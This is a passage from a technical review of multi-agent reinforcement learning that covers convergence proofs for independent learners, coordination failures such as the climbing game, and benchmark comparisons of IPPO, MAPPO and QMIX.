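Several convergence proofs get around the failure of the Markov property by exploiting the structure of particular games.

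### Zero-sum games and learning at two speeds

Some of the oldest convergence results concern fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the other players' past moves. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges in single-state games between two players with opposite interests. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a single-state game in which it never converges. Dov Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that it converges in single-state games where all players share one reward.

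"Converges" here means that the players' beliefs approach an equilibrium. By this definition, even the two fictitious-play learners who mismatch forever in the matching game converge, because their beliefs approach the coin-tossing equilibrium.

With several states, the payoffs themselves move. The value of an action in one state depends on play in later states, which the agents are still learning. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* reviews a solution by Muhammed Sayin and colleagues, in which each player learns at two speeds. For every state, a player keeps a belief about its opponent's policy and a table of Q-values for joint actions. After $c$ visits to the state, it revises the belief with step size $\alpha_c$ and the Q-values with step size $\beta_c$, chosen so that

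$$\frac{\beta_c}{\alpha_c} \to 0$$

For example, $\alpha_c = (c+1)^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_c = (c+1)^{-0.9}$ meet this condition. After a thousand visits, the beliefs move about 8 times as fast as the Q-values, and after a million, about 63 times as fast.

In any two-player zero-sum stochastic game, the beliefs and Q-values converge to an equilibrium with probability 1 if the players visit every state infinitely often and both step sizes shrink to zero slowly enough that their sums are infinite. The proof treats the Q-values as fixed while the beliefs adjust, so that each state looks like a single-round game played repeatedly. The players' separate Q-tables may not add up to zero during learning, even though the true payoffs do, and much of the proof shows that this discrepancy shrinks to zero. Each player's estimate of a state's value then tracks the value of the single-round game there, and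 the slow Q-value updates become a noisy version of Shapley's recursion and converge as it does.

These players watch each other's actions, so they aren't independent learners in the sense used here. The review reports that a version also converges for players who see only the state and their own rewards and may not know that an opponent exists. If such a player averages the rewards from each action, it updates its favorite actions far more often than the rest, and no theorem guarantees that this converges, even in zero-sum games with a single state. One fix is to choose every action with some positive probability and divide each step size by the probability of the action taken. An action chosen a tenth of the time then gets a step ten times as large, and on average all the estimates move at the same speed. Because the players never stop randomizing, they settle near an equilibrium instead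 of exactly on it.

The guarantees can be loose. When players observe actions but have to learn the rewards and transitions, the review bounds the final error in terms of $\epsilon$, the fraction of moves on which they explore. For rewards between $-1$ and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound on the error in the Q-values is $3{,}800\,\epsilon$. No Q-value can exceed 10, so guaranteeing an error below 1 would require exploring on fewer than one move in 3,800. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound.

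### Potential games

Simultaneous gradient steps are harmless if all the agents are, in effect, climbing the same hill. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define the games in which this happens. A stochastic game is a Markov potential game if there is a single function $\Phi_s$ of everyone's policies such that, whenever one agent changes its policy from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ and the rest stay put,

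$$V^i_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V^i_s(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$ and state $s$. Here $V^i_s$ is agent $i$'s expected return from state $s$. Games with a shared reward qualify automatically, with the team's return as the potential.

Matching pennies has no potential function. If the loser always turns over their penny, each turn changes that player's payoff from -1 to 1, so the potential would have to rise by 2. After four turns, both pennies are back to their original sides, but the potential would have risen by 8.

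In a potential game, the gradient of each agent's return with respect to its own policy equals the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to that policy. The agents' separate updates therefore add up to one step of gradient ascent on $\Phi$. With small enough steps, the agents reach a point where $\Phi$ is nearly flat. Leonardos and colleagues show that at such a point no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone, because an agent facing fixed partners is solving an ordinary induced MDP.

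The number of updates needed to reach an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating, grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ if agents know their exact gradients. If they estimate gradients from experience, it grows as $1/\epsilon^6$, so halving the error takes up to 64 times as many updates instead of 4. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lowered the exponent for sampled data to 5 and allowed very large state spaces, provided that a linear function can represent the values. The paper's bounds cover the average over a whole run, so they guarantee that some policy along the way is close to equilibrium, but an agent that knows only its own rewards may not be able to tell which one.

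It isn't always obvious which games have a potential. Leonardos and colleagues construct games in which every state is a potential game on its own but the whole game is not, because the agents' current actions affect which state comes next. They also construct Markov potential games that contain purely competitive states.

A designer may also not know whether the agents will be rivals or teammates. Ding and colleagues prove that one optimistic policy-gradient method finds approximate equilibria in both two-player zero-sum and fully cooperative Markov games, even if the players don't know which kind they are playing.

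### Holding policies still

Agents can also make their environment nearly stationary for a while by all keeping their policies fixed at the same time. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, point out that standard Q-learning can oscillate persistently even in repeated coordination games. Their variant divides time into long exploration phases. During each phase, every agent runs Q-learning while following a fixed baseline policy, apart from occasional experiments. Each agent therefore faces a nearly fixed MDP and can learn accurate Q-values for it. Between phases, an agent whose policy is no longer a best response may switch to one.

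Agents that always switch to a better action can fail to converge. Suppose two agents in the matching game start mismatched. Each correctly concludes that the other action would be better. If both switch, they mismatch again, and this can continue indefinitely. If each instead switches with probability one half, there is a one-half chance in each phase that exactly one of them switches, and they match from then on. The chance that they are still mismatched after ten phases is about one in a thousand.

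This method reaches equilibrium in weakly acyclic games. In these games, agents can get from any combination of deterministic policies to an equilibrium by switching only to best responses. Because the agents hesitate at random before switching policies, they eventually follow such a path. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) notes that weakly acyclic games include all team games with a shared reward and all Markov potential games with finitely many states.

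Some games have an excellent equilibrium that best responses never find. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*, give this example, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

From Middle and Center, the column player moves to Right, the row player answers with Bottom, the column player returns to Center, and the row player returns to Middle. This cycle can repeat forever, with an average payoff of 1.5 each, because Top and Left yield nothing unless both players choose them. Yongacoglu and colleagues let a dissatisfied agent try any policy, including ones that currently look worse. If the column player happens to try Left, Top becomes the row player's best response, and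 once both have moved there, neither gains by switching alone. With this change, a Q-learning method like Arslan and Yüksel's converges in a larger class of games that includes this one.

### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

Many games have none of these structures. For them, researchers usually settle for a weaker kind of equilibrium, which they define through regret. In a single-state game, an agent's regret after $T$ rounds is the difference between what the best single action would have earned against the moves the others actually made and what the agent did earn:

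$$\text{Regret}_i(T) = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i(b, a_{-i}^t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t)$$

Suppose the partner in the matching game plays its first action in 60 of 100 rounds, and the agent matches the partner in 50. The agent earns 500, but would have earned 600 by always playing the first action. Its regret is the difference, 100, or 1 per round. A no-regret algorithm drives the regret per round to zero in the long run. Efficient no-regret algorithms exist for single-state games, and they work however the other players behave.

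If every agent's regret per round goes to zero, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution $\mu$ over joint actions such that no agent would gain by committing in advance to a single action $b$:

$$\sum_{a} \mu(a)\, r_i(a) \;\geq\; \sum_{a} \mu(a)\, r_i(b, a_{-i}) \qquad \text{for every } i \text{ and } b$$

The link between the two follows from the definitions. If $\mu$ is the frequency of each joint action over $T$ rounds, the largest violation of the inequality equals the largest regret per round.

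A coarse correlated equilibrium can coordinate agents in ways that independent randomizing can't. In the matching game, one such equilibrium has both agents play their first action in half the rounds and their second action in the other half. They earn 10 every round, while an agent that committed to one action would earn only 5 on average. The fictitious players who always mismatch don't have low regret, because each has a regret of 5 per round even though their beliefs converge.

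In zero-sum games with one state, the average play of no-regret learners approaches equilibrium, but their current policies may keep cycling. An agent that stops learning and keeps its latest policy may therefore be easy to exploit.

### The hardness of general games

Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) asked in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* whether efficient no-regret learning extends to stochastic games when all the agents run the same algorithm. An agent could treat each complete policy as one action in a single-state game, but with 20 states and 5 actions per state, it would have about 95 trillion deterministic policies to compare.

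Foster and colleagues compare each agent with the best alternative policy, including policies with memory. Memory can help an agent when its partner's policy varies between episodes. Suppose each episode is ten rounds of the matching game, and a partner plays its first action throughout half the episodes and its second throughout the rest. A memoryless policy earns 50 per episode on average. An agent that infers the partner's choice from the first reward earns an average of 5 in the first round and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 95.

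In two-player games where agents use memoryless policies, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee both agents vanishing regret unless every problem in a class called PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. PPAD contains search problems whose solutions always exist but may be hard to find, and computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player single-round game is among the hardest of them. With three players, a slightly stronger assumption rules out such algorithms even if the agents can use policies with memory. If the rules of the game are unknown, the number of episodes needed to achieve vanishing regret grows exponentially with the number of players, even without any assumption about PPAD.

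The proof starts from an arbitrary two-player game and builds a stochastic game in which the players meet it repeatedly. A run of learning with little regret yields a short list of policy combinations. An agent with memory can infer from its opponent's moves which combination is in use and best-respond to it. Because the list is short, prediction methods from online learning let the agent do this with few mistakes. If this agent can't gain much, the players must at some point have played close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and a computer can extract those strategies from the list. A fast no-regret learning algorithm could therefore be used to compute Nash equilibria quickly.

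The hardness result also covers a central algorithm that knows the whole game and chooses everyone's policies, as long as the agents randomize independently of one another, so it is not specific to agents that know nothing about each other. Shared randomness makes it possible to compute a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently. In V-learning, an algorithm Foster and colleagues describe, agents do this by learning separately and afterwards using common random bits to pick the same moment from their training history. The hardness result still implies that their regret during learning does not vanish in general.

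In September 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues gave an algorithm for games with discounted rewards whose agents share no randomness and see only their own feedback. It works for any reward structure. Their starting point is a game that ends after $H$ steps, where the distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium after $T$ episodes shrinks in proportion to

$$T^{-3/(3H+1)}$$

Leaving out constants, an error of 0.1 takes about 215 episodes when $H = 2$ and about 20 billion when $H = 10$.

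Discounting limits $H$, because an agent can ignore rewards far enough in the future. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, everything after step 44 is worth less than 0.1 in total, and everything after step 66 less than 0.01. The required $H$ thus grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. The running time is therefore quasi-polynomial, roughly $n^{\log n}$ for a problem of size $n$. When $n$ is 1,000, that is about $10^{30}$, compared with $10^{9}$ for $n^3$ and $10^{301}$ for $2^n$.

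Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if the hardest problems in PPAD take nearly exponential time, an assumption known as "ETH for PPAD". Together the two results leave little room for a much faster general method. The lower bound applies when the required accuracy tightens as the game grows, so it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm for a fixed, modest accuracy. The upper bound is of little practical use. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula with $H = 44$ guarantees an error of 0.1 only after about $10^{44}$ episodes.

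### How long learned skills last

Agents may be useful to one another long before they converge, if what they have learned stays valid for a while. Malenfant asks how long it stays valid. Suppose an agent finds that nearly all successful runs of a task include finding a key, reaching a door and opening it, in that order. The pattern's coverage is the share of successful runs that contain it. As other agents learn, new ways to succeed may appear and old ones may stop working, so coverage can fall.

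Malenfant's bound follows from how far the partner's policy can move. Let $p_0$ be the initial probability of success, $m$ the amount by which coverage exceeds the level the agent needs, and $H - 1$ the largest number of steps in a run. If the partner's policy changes by at most $c\eta$ per episode, where $\eta$ is its learning rate and $c$ is a constant, the pattern keeps the required coverage for at least

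$$\left\lfloor \frac{m\, p_0}{c\,\eta\,(H-1)} \right\rfloor$$

episodes. If coverage starts at 95 percent and the agent needs 80, $m$ is 0.15. With half of all runs succeeding, ten steps per run and a change of at most 0.0001 per episode, the pattern survives at least 75 episodes. Halving the partner's learning rate doubles this to 150. The success rate enters because coverage counts only successful runs, so when few runs succeed, a small change in overall behavior can alter a large share of them.

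The bound is a minimum, and a pattern can last forever if the partner stops changing or moves back and forth. To get an upper limit, Malenfant assumes "effective conflict", meaning that the partner keeps learning in a direction that erodes the pattern. Both limits on the lifetime are then proportional to $1/\eta$. In one example game, the partner either keeps a route open or diverts the agent, and earns 1 more by diverting. Suppose coverage starts at 90 percent, the agent needs 60 percent, and $\eta$ is 0.01. By the theorem, the pattern then ends between episodes 241 and 7,408. Following the partner's gradient through the game puts the end at about episode 1,160.

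In a small corridor simulation that Malenfant could solve exactly, lifetimes were almost perfectly proportional to $1/\eta$. The evidence from learned partners is much weaker. Malenfant tested whether falling coverage predicts failure with an old partner in Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which agents must cooperate to collect food. The measure chosen in advance scored 0.526 for ranking impending failures above other cases, where 1 is perfect, while the trend in rewards scored 0.743. A measure based on the recent decline in coverage scored 0.971, but Malenfant chose it after seeing the results and tested it on the same eight pairings.

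### Equilibria that nobody would choose

The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game. With the payoffs used earlier, the potential is 0 when both players cooperate, 2 when only one defects and 3 when both do, so independent gradient learners who play single rounds without memory climb toward mutual defection. The convergence theorem holds, but each player earns 1 there instead of the 3 each would earn if both cooperated.

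Even agents that share rewards can settle on a poor equilibrium. Suppose both agents receive 10 if they match on the first action but 1 if they match on the second. If they begin a phase of Arslan and Yüksel's method on the second action, each is already best-responding, so neither has a reason to switch. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) points out that such algorithms reach equilibrium without guaranteeing the best outcome for a team, and develops an alternative that aims for that outcome.

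The hardness results are also an incomplete guide to practice, because they concern the worst game in a class. Foster and colleagues built the games in their proof to encode a difficult computation, and real games often have structure that the worst case lacks. Programs based on no-regret algorithms have produced some of the strongest play in poker and Diplomacy. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) studies agents whose actions affect each other's rewards but not each other's state transitions, such as radios that interfere with one another. Each agent's average regret against any fixed memoryless policy shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Ten agents with 100 states each have $10^{20}$ joint states, but the learning time depends on the separate sets of 100. The result does not cover robots that can block each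 other's way.

A designer may not be able to tell which theorem applies to a particular game. Checking directly whether a game is weakly acyclic means tracing paths through all the joint policies, and two agents with 20 states and 5 actions each have about $9 \times 10^{27}$ of them. Yongacoglu and colleagues offer easier tests for their larger class of games. In a two-player game, for example, it can be enough to find one deterministic equilibrium from which any player who deviates alone does strictly worse.

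## Does ignoring teammates cost performance on shared tasks?

Agents that share a reward have no conflict of interest, so when they do badly, the cause is how they learned or what they could observe. Their designer needs to know whether agents that treat their teammates as part of the environment earn less reward than agents that represent them separately.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier found little difference between independent and joint-action learners in the matching game. Both kinds used Boltzmann exploration, which chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$. At a high temperature $\tau$ the choice is almost random, and as $\tau$ falls the agents pick the action with the higher Q-value more often. Over 100 trials, the independent learners coordinated quickly and reached each of the two good equilibria about half the time.

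Claus and Boutilier also state a theorem for games with one state and a shared reward. For both kinds of learner, the probability of playing a deterministic equilibrium approaches 1 if the agents lower their learning rates at a suitable speed, keep trying every action, and explore less and less often. Their argument, which they call somewhat informal, is that an agent that explores while its partner keeps playing the same action will discover any better reply and switch to it. As exploration decreases, the agents become less likely to leave an equilibrium by accident.

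The theorem is silent on which equilibrium they reach. In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, agent A picks a column, agent B picks a row, and both receive the number in the cell:

| | A plays 1 | A plays 2 | A plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Early in training, B explores nearly at random. A's three actions then average −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so A comes to prefer its third action and avoid its first, which could lead to 11. B's actions average −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67, so B also comes to prefer its third action, and they get 5. While A stays there, B discovers that its second action yields 6. Once B has switched, A finds that its own second action yields 7. They stop there because either agent would get −30 by trying its first action alone, and they could reach 11 only by both switching at the same time.

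A would have preferred its first action from the start only if B had played its own first action more than about 65 percent of the time and split the rest evenly among its other actions. An exploring partner chooses that action far less often.

Joint-action learners fail in the same way. Their table includes the 11, but they weight its entries by their beliefs about the partner and arrive at the same averages. To make use of the extra information, Claus and Boutilier had these learners explore partly according to the best reward each action could bring if the partner matched it. In a related game with a moderate penalty for mismatching, two versions of this rule reached the best equilibrium every time. Claus and Boutilier thought little could be done for independent learners, which have no such table.

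### Relative overgeneralization

Researchers call this tendency to choose safe actions relative overgeneralization. An agent judges each action by its results across all the actions a partner might take, so it prefers an action that works tolerably with most of them to an action that works best with the right one. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, credit the term to R. P. Wiegand and describe the problem as a landscape with a broad low hill and a narrow high peak. A randomly chosen partner action is more likely to land on the hill, so the hill looks better.

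They add that this bias favors robust solutions, which a designer may sometimes want. In the climbing game, if B still slips to a random other action more than about 22 percent of the time after training, the pair does better with A playing its third action and B aiming for its second than with both aiming for the reward of 11. The bias is a mistake when the partner's randomness is temporary, as exploration usually is.

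### Five coordination problems

Relative overgeneralization is only one way for a team to fail. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) distinguishes five problems, and fixing one can make another worse.

Their "Pareto-selection problem" arises when a team has several best equilibria and combining actions from different ones gives a worse result. In the matching game, each agent can know that both actions belong to a perfect outcome and still choose one that doesn't match its teammate's. The second problem on their list, nonstationarity, arises because teammates change their behavior as they learn.

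The game's rewards may also be noisy. In one variant of the climbing game, the middle cell gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of 7. An agent that receives 14 and then 0 for the same action cannot tell whether its partner acted differently or the reward changed by chance.

Exploration by teammates adds noise of its own, which Matignon and colleagues call the alter-exploration problem. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\epsilon$, at least one of them is exploring with probability

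$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^n$$

If each agent explores independently with probability $\epsilon = 0.05$, at least one agent is exploring about 10 percent of the time in a team of two and 40 percent in a team of ten. Agents in a large team can therefore spend much of their training adjusting to exploratory actions that their teammates don't intend to repeat.

The last problem is the shadowed equilibrium, which formalizes the trap in the climbing game. An outcome shadows an equilibrium if the worst result of one agent deviating is lower from the equilibrium than from that outcome. In the climbing game, deviating from the equilibria with payoffs of 11 and 7 can bring −30, while deviating from the corner outcome with a payoff of 5 brings 0 at worst, so the corner shadows both equilibria.

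### Learning more from success than from failure

All the remedies that Matignon and colleagues tested keep the agents independent. What changes is how much an agent learns from a disappointing reward.

The most extreme version, distributed Q-learning, never lowers an estimate. Each agent remembers the best result of each action, so in the climbing game A values its actions at 11, 7 and 6 and chooses correctly. If several equilibria are equally good, a rule for keeping the current choice settles the tie. The method provably finds the best joint policy if the game has no randomness. In the noisy variant, however, the agents prefer the middle cell, which sometimes gives 14, to the cell that reliably gives 11, because they remember only the best results.

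Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise that uses a larger learning rate when a reward is above the agent's estimate and a smaller one when it is below. With rates of 0.1 and 0.01, an agent that expects 5 and receives 11 raises its estimate to 5.6. If it expects 5 and receives −30, it lowers its estimate only to 4.65, where plain Q-learning at 0.1 would lower it to 1.5. Against a random partner, each estimate settles around the point where the upward and downward corrections balance. For the three actions, these points are about 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4 for A, and 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2 for B. Both agents now rank their first action highest.

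Lenient learners start out almost that optimistic and become less so. In the algorithm by Panait and colleagues, each action has a temperature that falls slightly every time the agent takes that action, and the agent ignores fewer low rewards as the temperature falls. With their settings, an agent learns from only about one in a hundred lower-than-expected rewards during an action's first thousand uses, from half of them by about 1,430 uses, and from nearly all by 2,000. The rationale is that early bad results are probably due to a partner that was still experimenting, and later ones to the game itself.

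The table gives the percentage of runs that ended on the best joint action. In the penalty game, agents receive a reward of 10 for matching on either of two actions, −100 for mixing the two, and 2 for a safe alternative. The lenient results come from experiments by Panait and colleagues and the rest from Matignon and colleagues, so small differences between the two sets mean little.

| Learner | Penalty game | Climbing game | Climbing, middle cell noisy | Climbing, all cells noisy |
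|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 97 | 16 | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 7 | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Lenient learning | not tested | 99 | 99.9 | 94 |

Plain Q-learning's 97 percent success rate in the penalty game is surprising because Claus and Boutilier had found that a penalty of −100 almost guarantees the safe outcome. The difference comes from the exploration schedule. Matignon and colleagues chose the best schedule by intuition and trial and error, and they warn that changing a single setting can turn success into failure. They left lenient learning out of their tests because its settings are hard to choose.

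The learning rates of these learners reflect an assumption that low rewards are usually due to teammates' exploration. When that assumption is false, the learners overestimate the value of risky actions. For example, an action that gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability has an expected value of 0, but the hysteretic learner above would value it at about 8.

### When stored experience goes stale

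Deep Q-learning replaces Q-learning's table of values with a neural network and relies on a replay buffer to keep the network stable. Outdated records of teammates in that buffer are a serious problem for independent learners. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an independent learner without a buffer can often track its teammates, but one that keeps training on obsolete records is very unlikely to. Earlier researchers had kept the buffer short or switched it off, which made learning less data-efficient and less stable.

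One of their two repairs weights each record by the probability that the teammates would take the recorded actions now, divided by the probability when the record was made. Suppose the partner in the matching game used to play its first action with probability 0.8 and now plays it with probability 0.3. Among old records of the focal agent's first action, those that earned 10 get a weight of $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$, and those that earned 0 get $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$. The corrected average is $0.8 \times 0.375 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 3.5 \times 0 = 3$, which is the action's current value.

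The weights multiply across teammates, so they can become very large. If ten teammates have each doubled the probability of their recorded action, the record counts 1,024 times as much. The correction is also only approximate when agents see different parts of the state. The other repair uses no weights. It adds a "fingerprint" to each agent's input, a short label that indicates how old the record is, so the network can learn separate values for separate periods of training. Foerster and colleagues report that both methods made replay work on a StarCraft combat task.

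Neither repair leaves the agents fully independent during training. Computing the weights requires every teammate's action probabilities, which only someone running the whole team is likely to have.

### The StarCraft dispute

PPO is a natural candidate for independent learning because it collects fresh experience, trains on it a few times and discards it, rather than keeping a long-lived replay buffer. In 2020 and 2021, two groups tested PPO on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which each unit on one side is a separate agent with limited sight and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy.

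*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared independent PPO (IPPO), whose critic receives only the agent's own observations, with multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), whose critic receives the full state, and with QMIX, which combines the agents' values into a team value. IPPO beat both on several hard maps. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) then tested all three methods on 23 maps and found a different ranking. The table gives median win rates in percent.

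| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 | QMIX, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 | 84.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 8.95 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| 27m_vs_30m | not compared | not compared | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 |

MAPPO's win rate on the "corridor" map rose from 0% to 100% between the two papers. Because its gap with IPPO disappeared when a different group implemented MAPPO, the gap is poor evidence about the value of a centralized critic. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had taken the 2020 MAPPO figures from another group's paper, but their own version with a full-state critic also did substantially worse than IPPO on hard maps.

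Yu and colleagues offer a likely explanation. The benchmark's full state omits some information in an agent's own observation, such as which actions it can take and how far away its allies and enemies are. A centralized critic given only that state therefore has less information about the agent it evaluates. Joining all the agents' observations also worked badly, particularly with many agents, because the input became so large. Adding each agent's own observation to the full state worked well.

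Other settings mattered as much. On the hardest maps, MAPPO did well when it trained 5 or 10 times on each batch of data and poorly when it trained 15 times. Splitting the batch into four parts made it fail on every map Yu and colleagues selected for that test. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues varied the network size, batch size and observation history from map to map, which they describe as modest tuning.

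### Why clipping helped

The two groups agree about one ingredient. PPO compares an action's new probability with its old one. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two and $A$ estimates how much better the action did than expected, PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action had probability 0.5 and turned out well, raising its probability above 0.6 does not improve the objective any further. This removes the incentive for large changes in a single update.

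Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO performed poorly on all six maps they examined when they removed clipping from both the policy and the critic. Lowering the learning rate instead did not restore its performance. They suggest that clipping keeps each agent's environment from changing too abruptly. Yu and colleagues offer the same hypothesis and found that clipping thresholds $\epsilon$ at or above 0.2 often gave worse results.

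The hypothesis is reasonable, but neither experiment isolates it, because clipping also stabilizes PPO when there is only one agent. Even with clipping, the team's joint policy can change a lot in one update. If ten agents each raise the probability of one action by 20 percent, the corresponding joint action becomes 6.2 times as likely.

### What the benchmark could not show

The IPPO agents in both studies were not fully independent. They shared the parameters of one network, except on one task in Yu and colleagues' experiments where the agents had different roles. Each agent therefore learned from the others' experience, and a single update changed them all. Tan's hunters had already learned faster when they pooled their policies. The comparison between IPPO and MAPPO therefore tests what information the critic should receive. It provides little evidence about robots or companies that train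 separately and share nothing. Teammates that share a network may also settle on conventions that separately trained agents would not know.

Many of the maps were also too easy to reveal differences between the methods. On 12 of Yu and colleagues' 23 maps, IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX all won at least 95 percent of their games. On the harder maps, results varied so much between training runs that small gaps could easily be due to chance. IPPO's win rate on "6h_vs_8z" had a standard deviation of 33 points over six runs. Confirming MAPPO's lead of about 4 points on that map would take roughly 300 runs of each method.

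The StarCraft maps do not seem to produce the relative overgeneralization seen in the climbing game. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that a long battle breaks one hard simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones, because a unit can see where its allies are heading and follow. They confirmed that IPPO still suffers from relative overgeneralization in a hunting game that penalizes hunting alone, so its success in StarCraft doesn't refute Claus and Boutilier.

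Yu and colleagues' other games are more informative. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own, but MAPPO's critic also receives each player's own cards. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 points and MAPPO 23.89. MAPPO led by about half a point with three players, one point with four and 2.3 points with five. In Google's football simulator, every agent sees the full state, so IPPO and MAPPO are the same algorithm. That algorithm scored in 66 to 95 percent of attempts across six scenarios, while QMIX, designed for teams, scored in 3 to 16 percent.

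Together, these results suggest that the centralized critic helped by supplying hidden information. MAPPO's critic estimates the value of a state without taking teammates' actions as input, so in that respect it represents teammates no better than IPPO's critic does.

An agent can sometimes recover hidden information by remembering past observations. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) tested a task in which each of two agents must reach a target that only the other one knows. Independent deep Q-learning did worse than the team methods until it had a recurrent network, and then it matched them. In a cooperative version of Space Invaders, where everything is visible and the players cannot block each other, independent Q-learning did well without memory, though MAPPO still beat it. The paper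 used default settings throughout, so its rankings have the same weakness as the StarCraft ones.

### The price of decentralization

All these comparisons rank methods against one another, and the top-ranked method can still fall far short of what the team could achieve. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, chose problems small enough for a conventional planning program to find a nearly optimal solution, then measured how much more each learned policy cost than that solution.

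Their system has four components that wear out, and one agent looks after each. At every step an agent can do nothing, inspect its component or repair it. Inspections are imperfect, and every agent receives a penalty if the system fails. The researchers varied how many components must work for the system to run. The system has three spares if it needs only one working component, and none if it needs all four.

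The following table, calculated from the costs they report, shows by what percentage the best of ten training runs exceeded the nearly optimal cost.

| Method | Needs 4 of 4 | Needs 3 of 4 | Needs 2 of 4 | Needs 1 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One controller chooses the joint action | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Agents see everything, choose separately | 0.3 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| MAPPO | 0.1 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
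| IPPO | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| QMIX | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 12.5 |

Across all methods in which agents choose separately, the average loss rose from 0.3 percent with no spares to 10.3 percent with three. IPPO and MAPPO performed similarly, and neither was consistently better. The gap was larger between choosing one joint action and choosing four separate ones, and it persisted even with centralized training or when every agent could see everything.

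A two-agent case shows why spares make coordination harder. Suppose each agent maintains one component, both components have failed, a repair costs 1 and a system failure costs 10. If the system needs both components, each agent should repair whatever the other does. If it needs only one, exactly one agent should repair. In that case, if an agent's partner repairs half the time, the team's average cost is 1.5 if the agent repairs and 5.5 if it doesn't. Both agents therefore repair, and the team spends 1 more than necessary. Either agent could then save the team 1 by stopping, but if both stop at once, the cost is 10. Bhustali and colleagues prove that value-decomposition networks, which add up the agents' values, always make both agents repair, and that QMIX ranks the joint actions identically whether or not there is a spare.

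They also repeated the climbing game for 25 rounds at a time, where perfect play scores 275. A single controller choosing every agent's action always scored 275. When each agent chose its own action, policy-gradient methods mostly scored less, often settling for 7 a round, with or without a centralized critic. Recent algorithms, including ones trained with central information, therefore still have the problem reported in 1998.

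These losses are moderate. The learned policies did far better than the best fixed maintenance schedule that Bhustali and colleagues could find, which cost 39 percent more than the optimum with three spares. Part of the remaining gap between the learned policies and the optimum may also be ordinary training error. Nobody knows how the losses grow in a system with hundreds of components, because the optimal solution is too hard to compute at that size.

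### More agents in less space

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) tested independent Q-learning with 2 to 288 agents that had to reach a single goal on square grids 8 to 32 cells wide. The agents reliably succeeded only on small, sparsely filled grids. Success fell toward zero as agents filled more of the grid, and at a fixed density it also fell as the grid grew. In conditions between reliable success and near-zero success, coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed.

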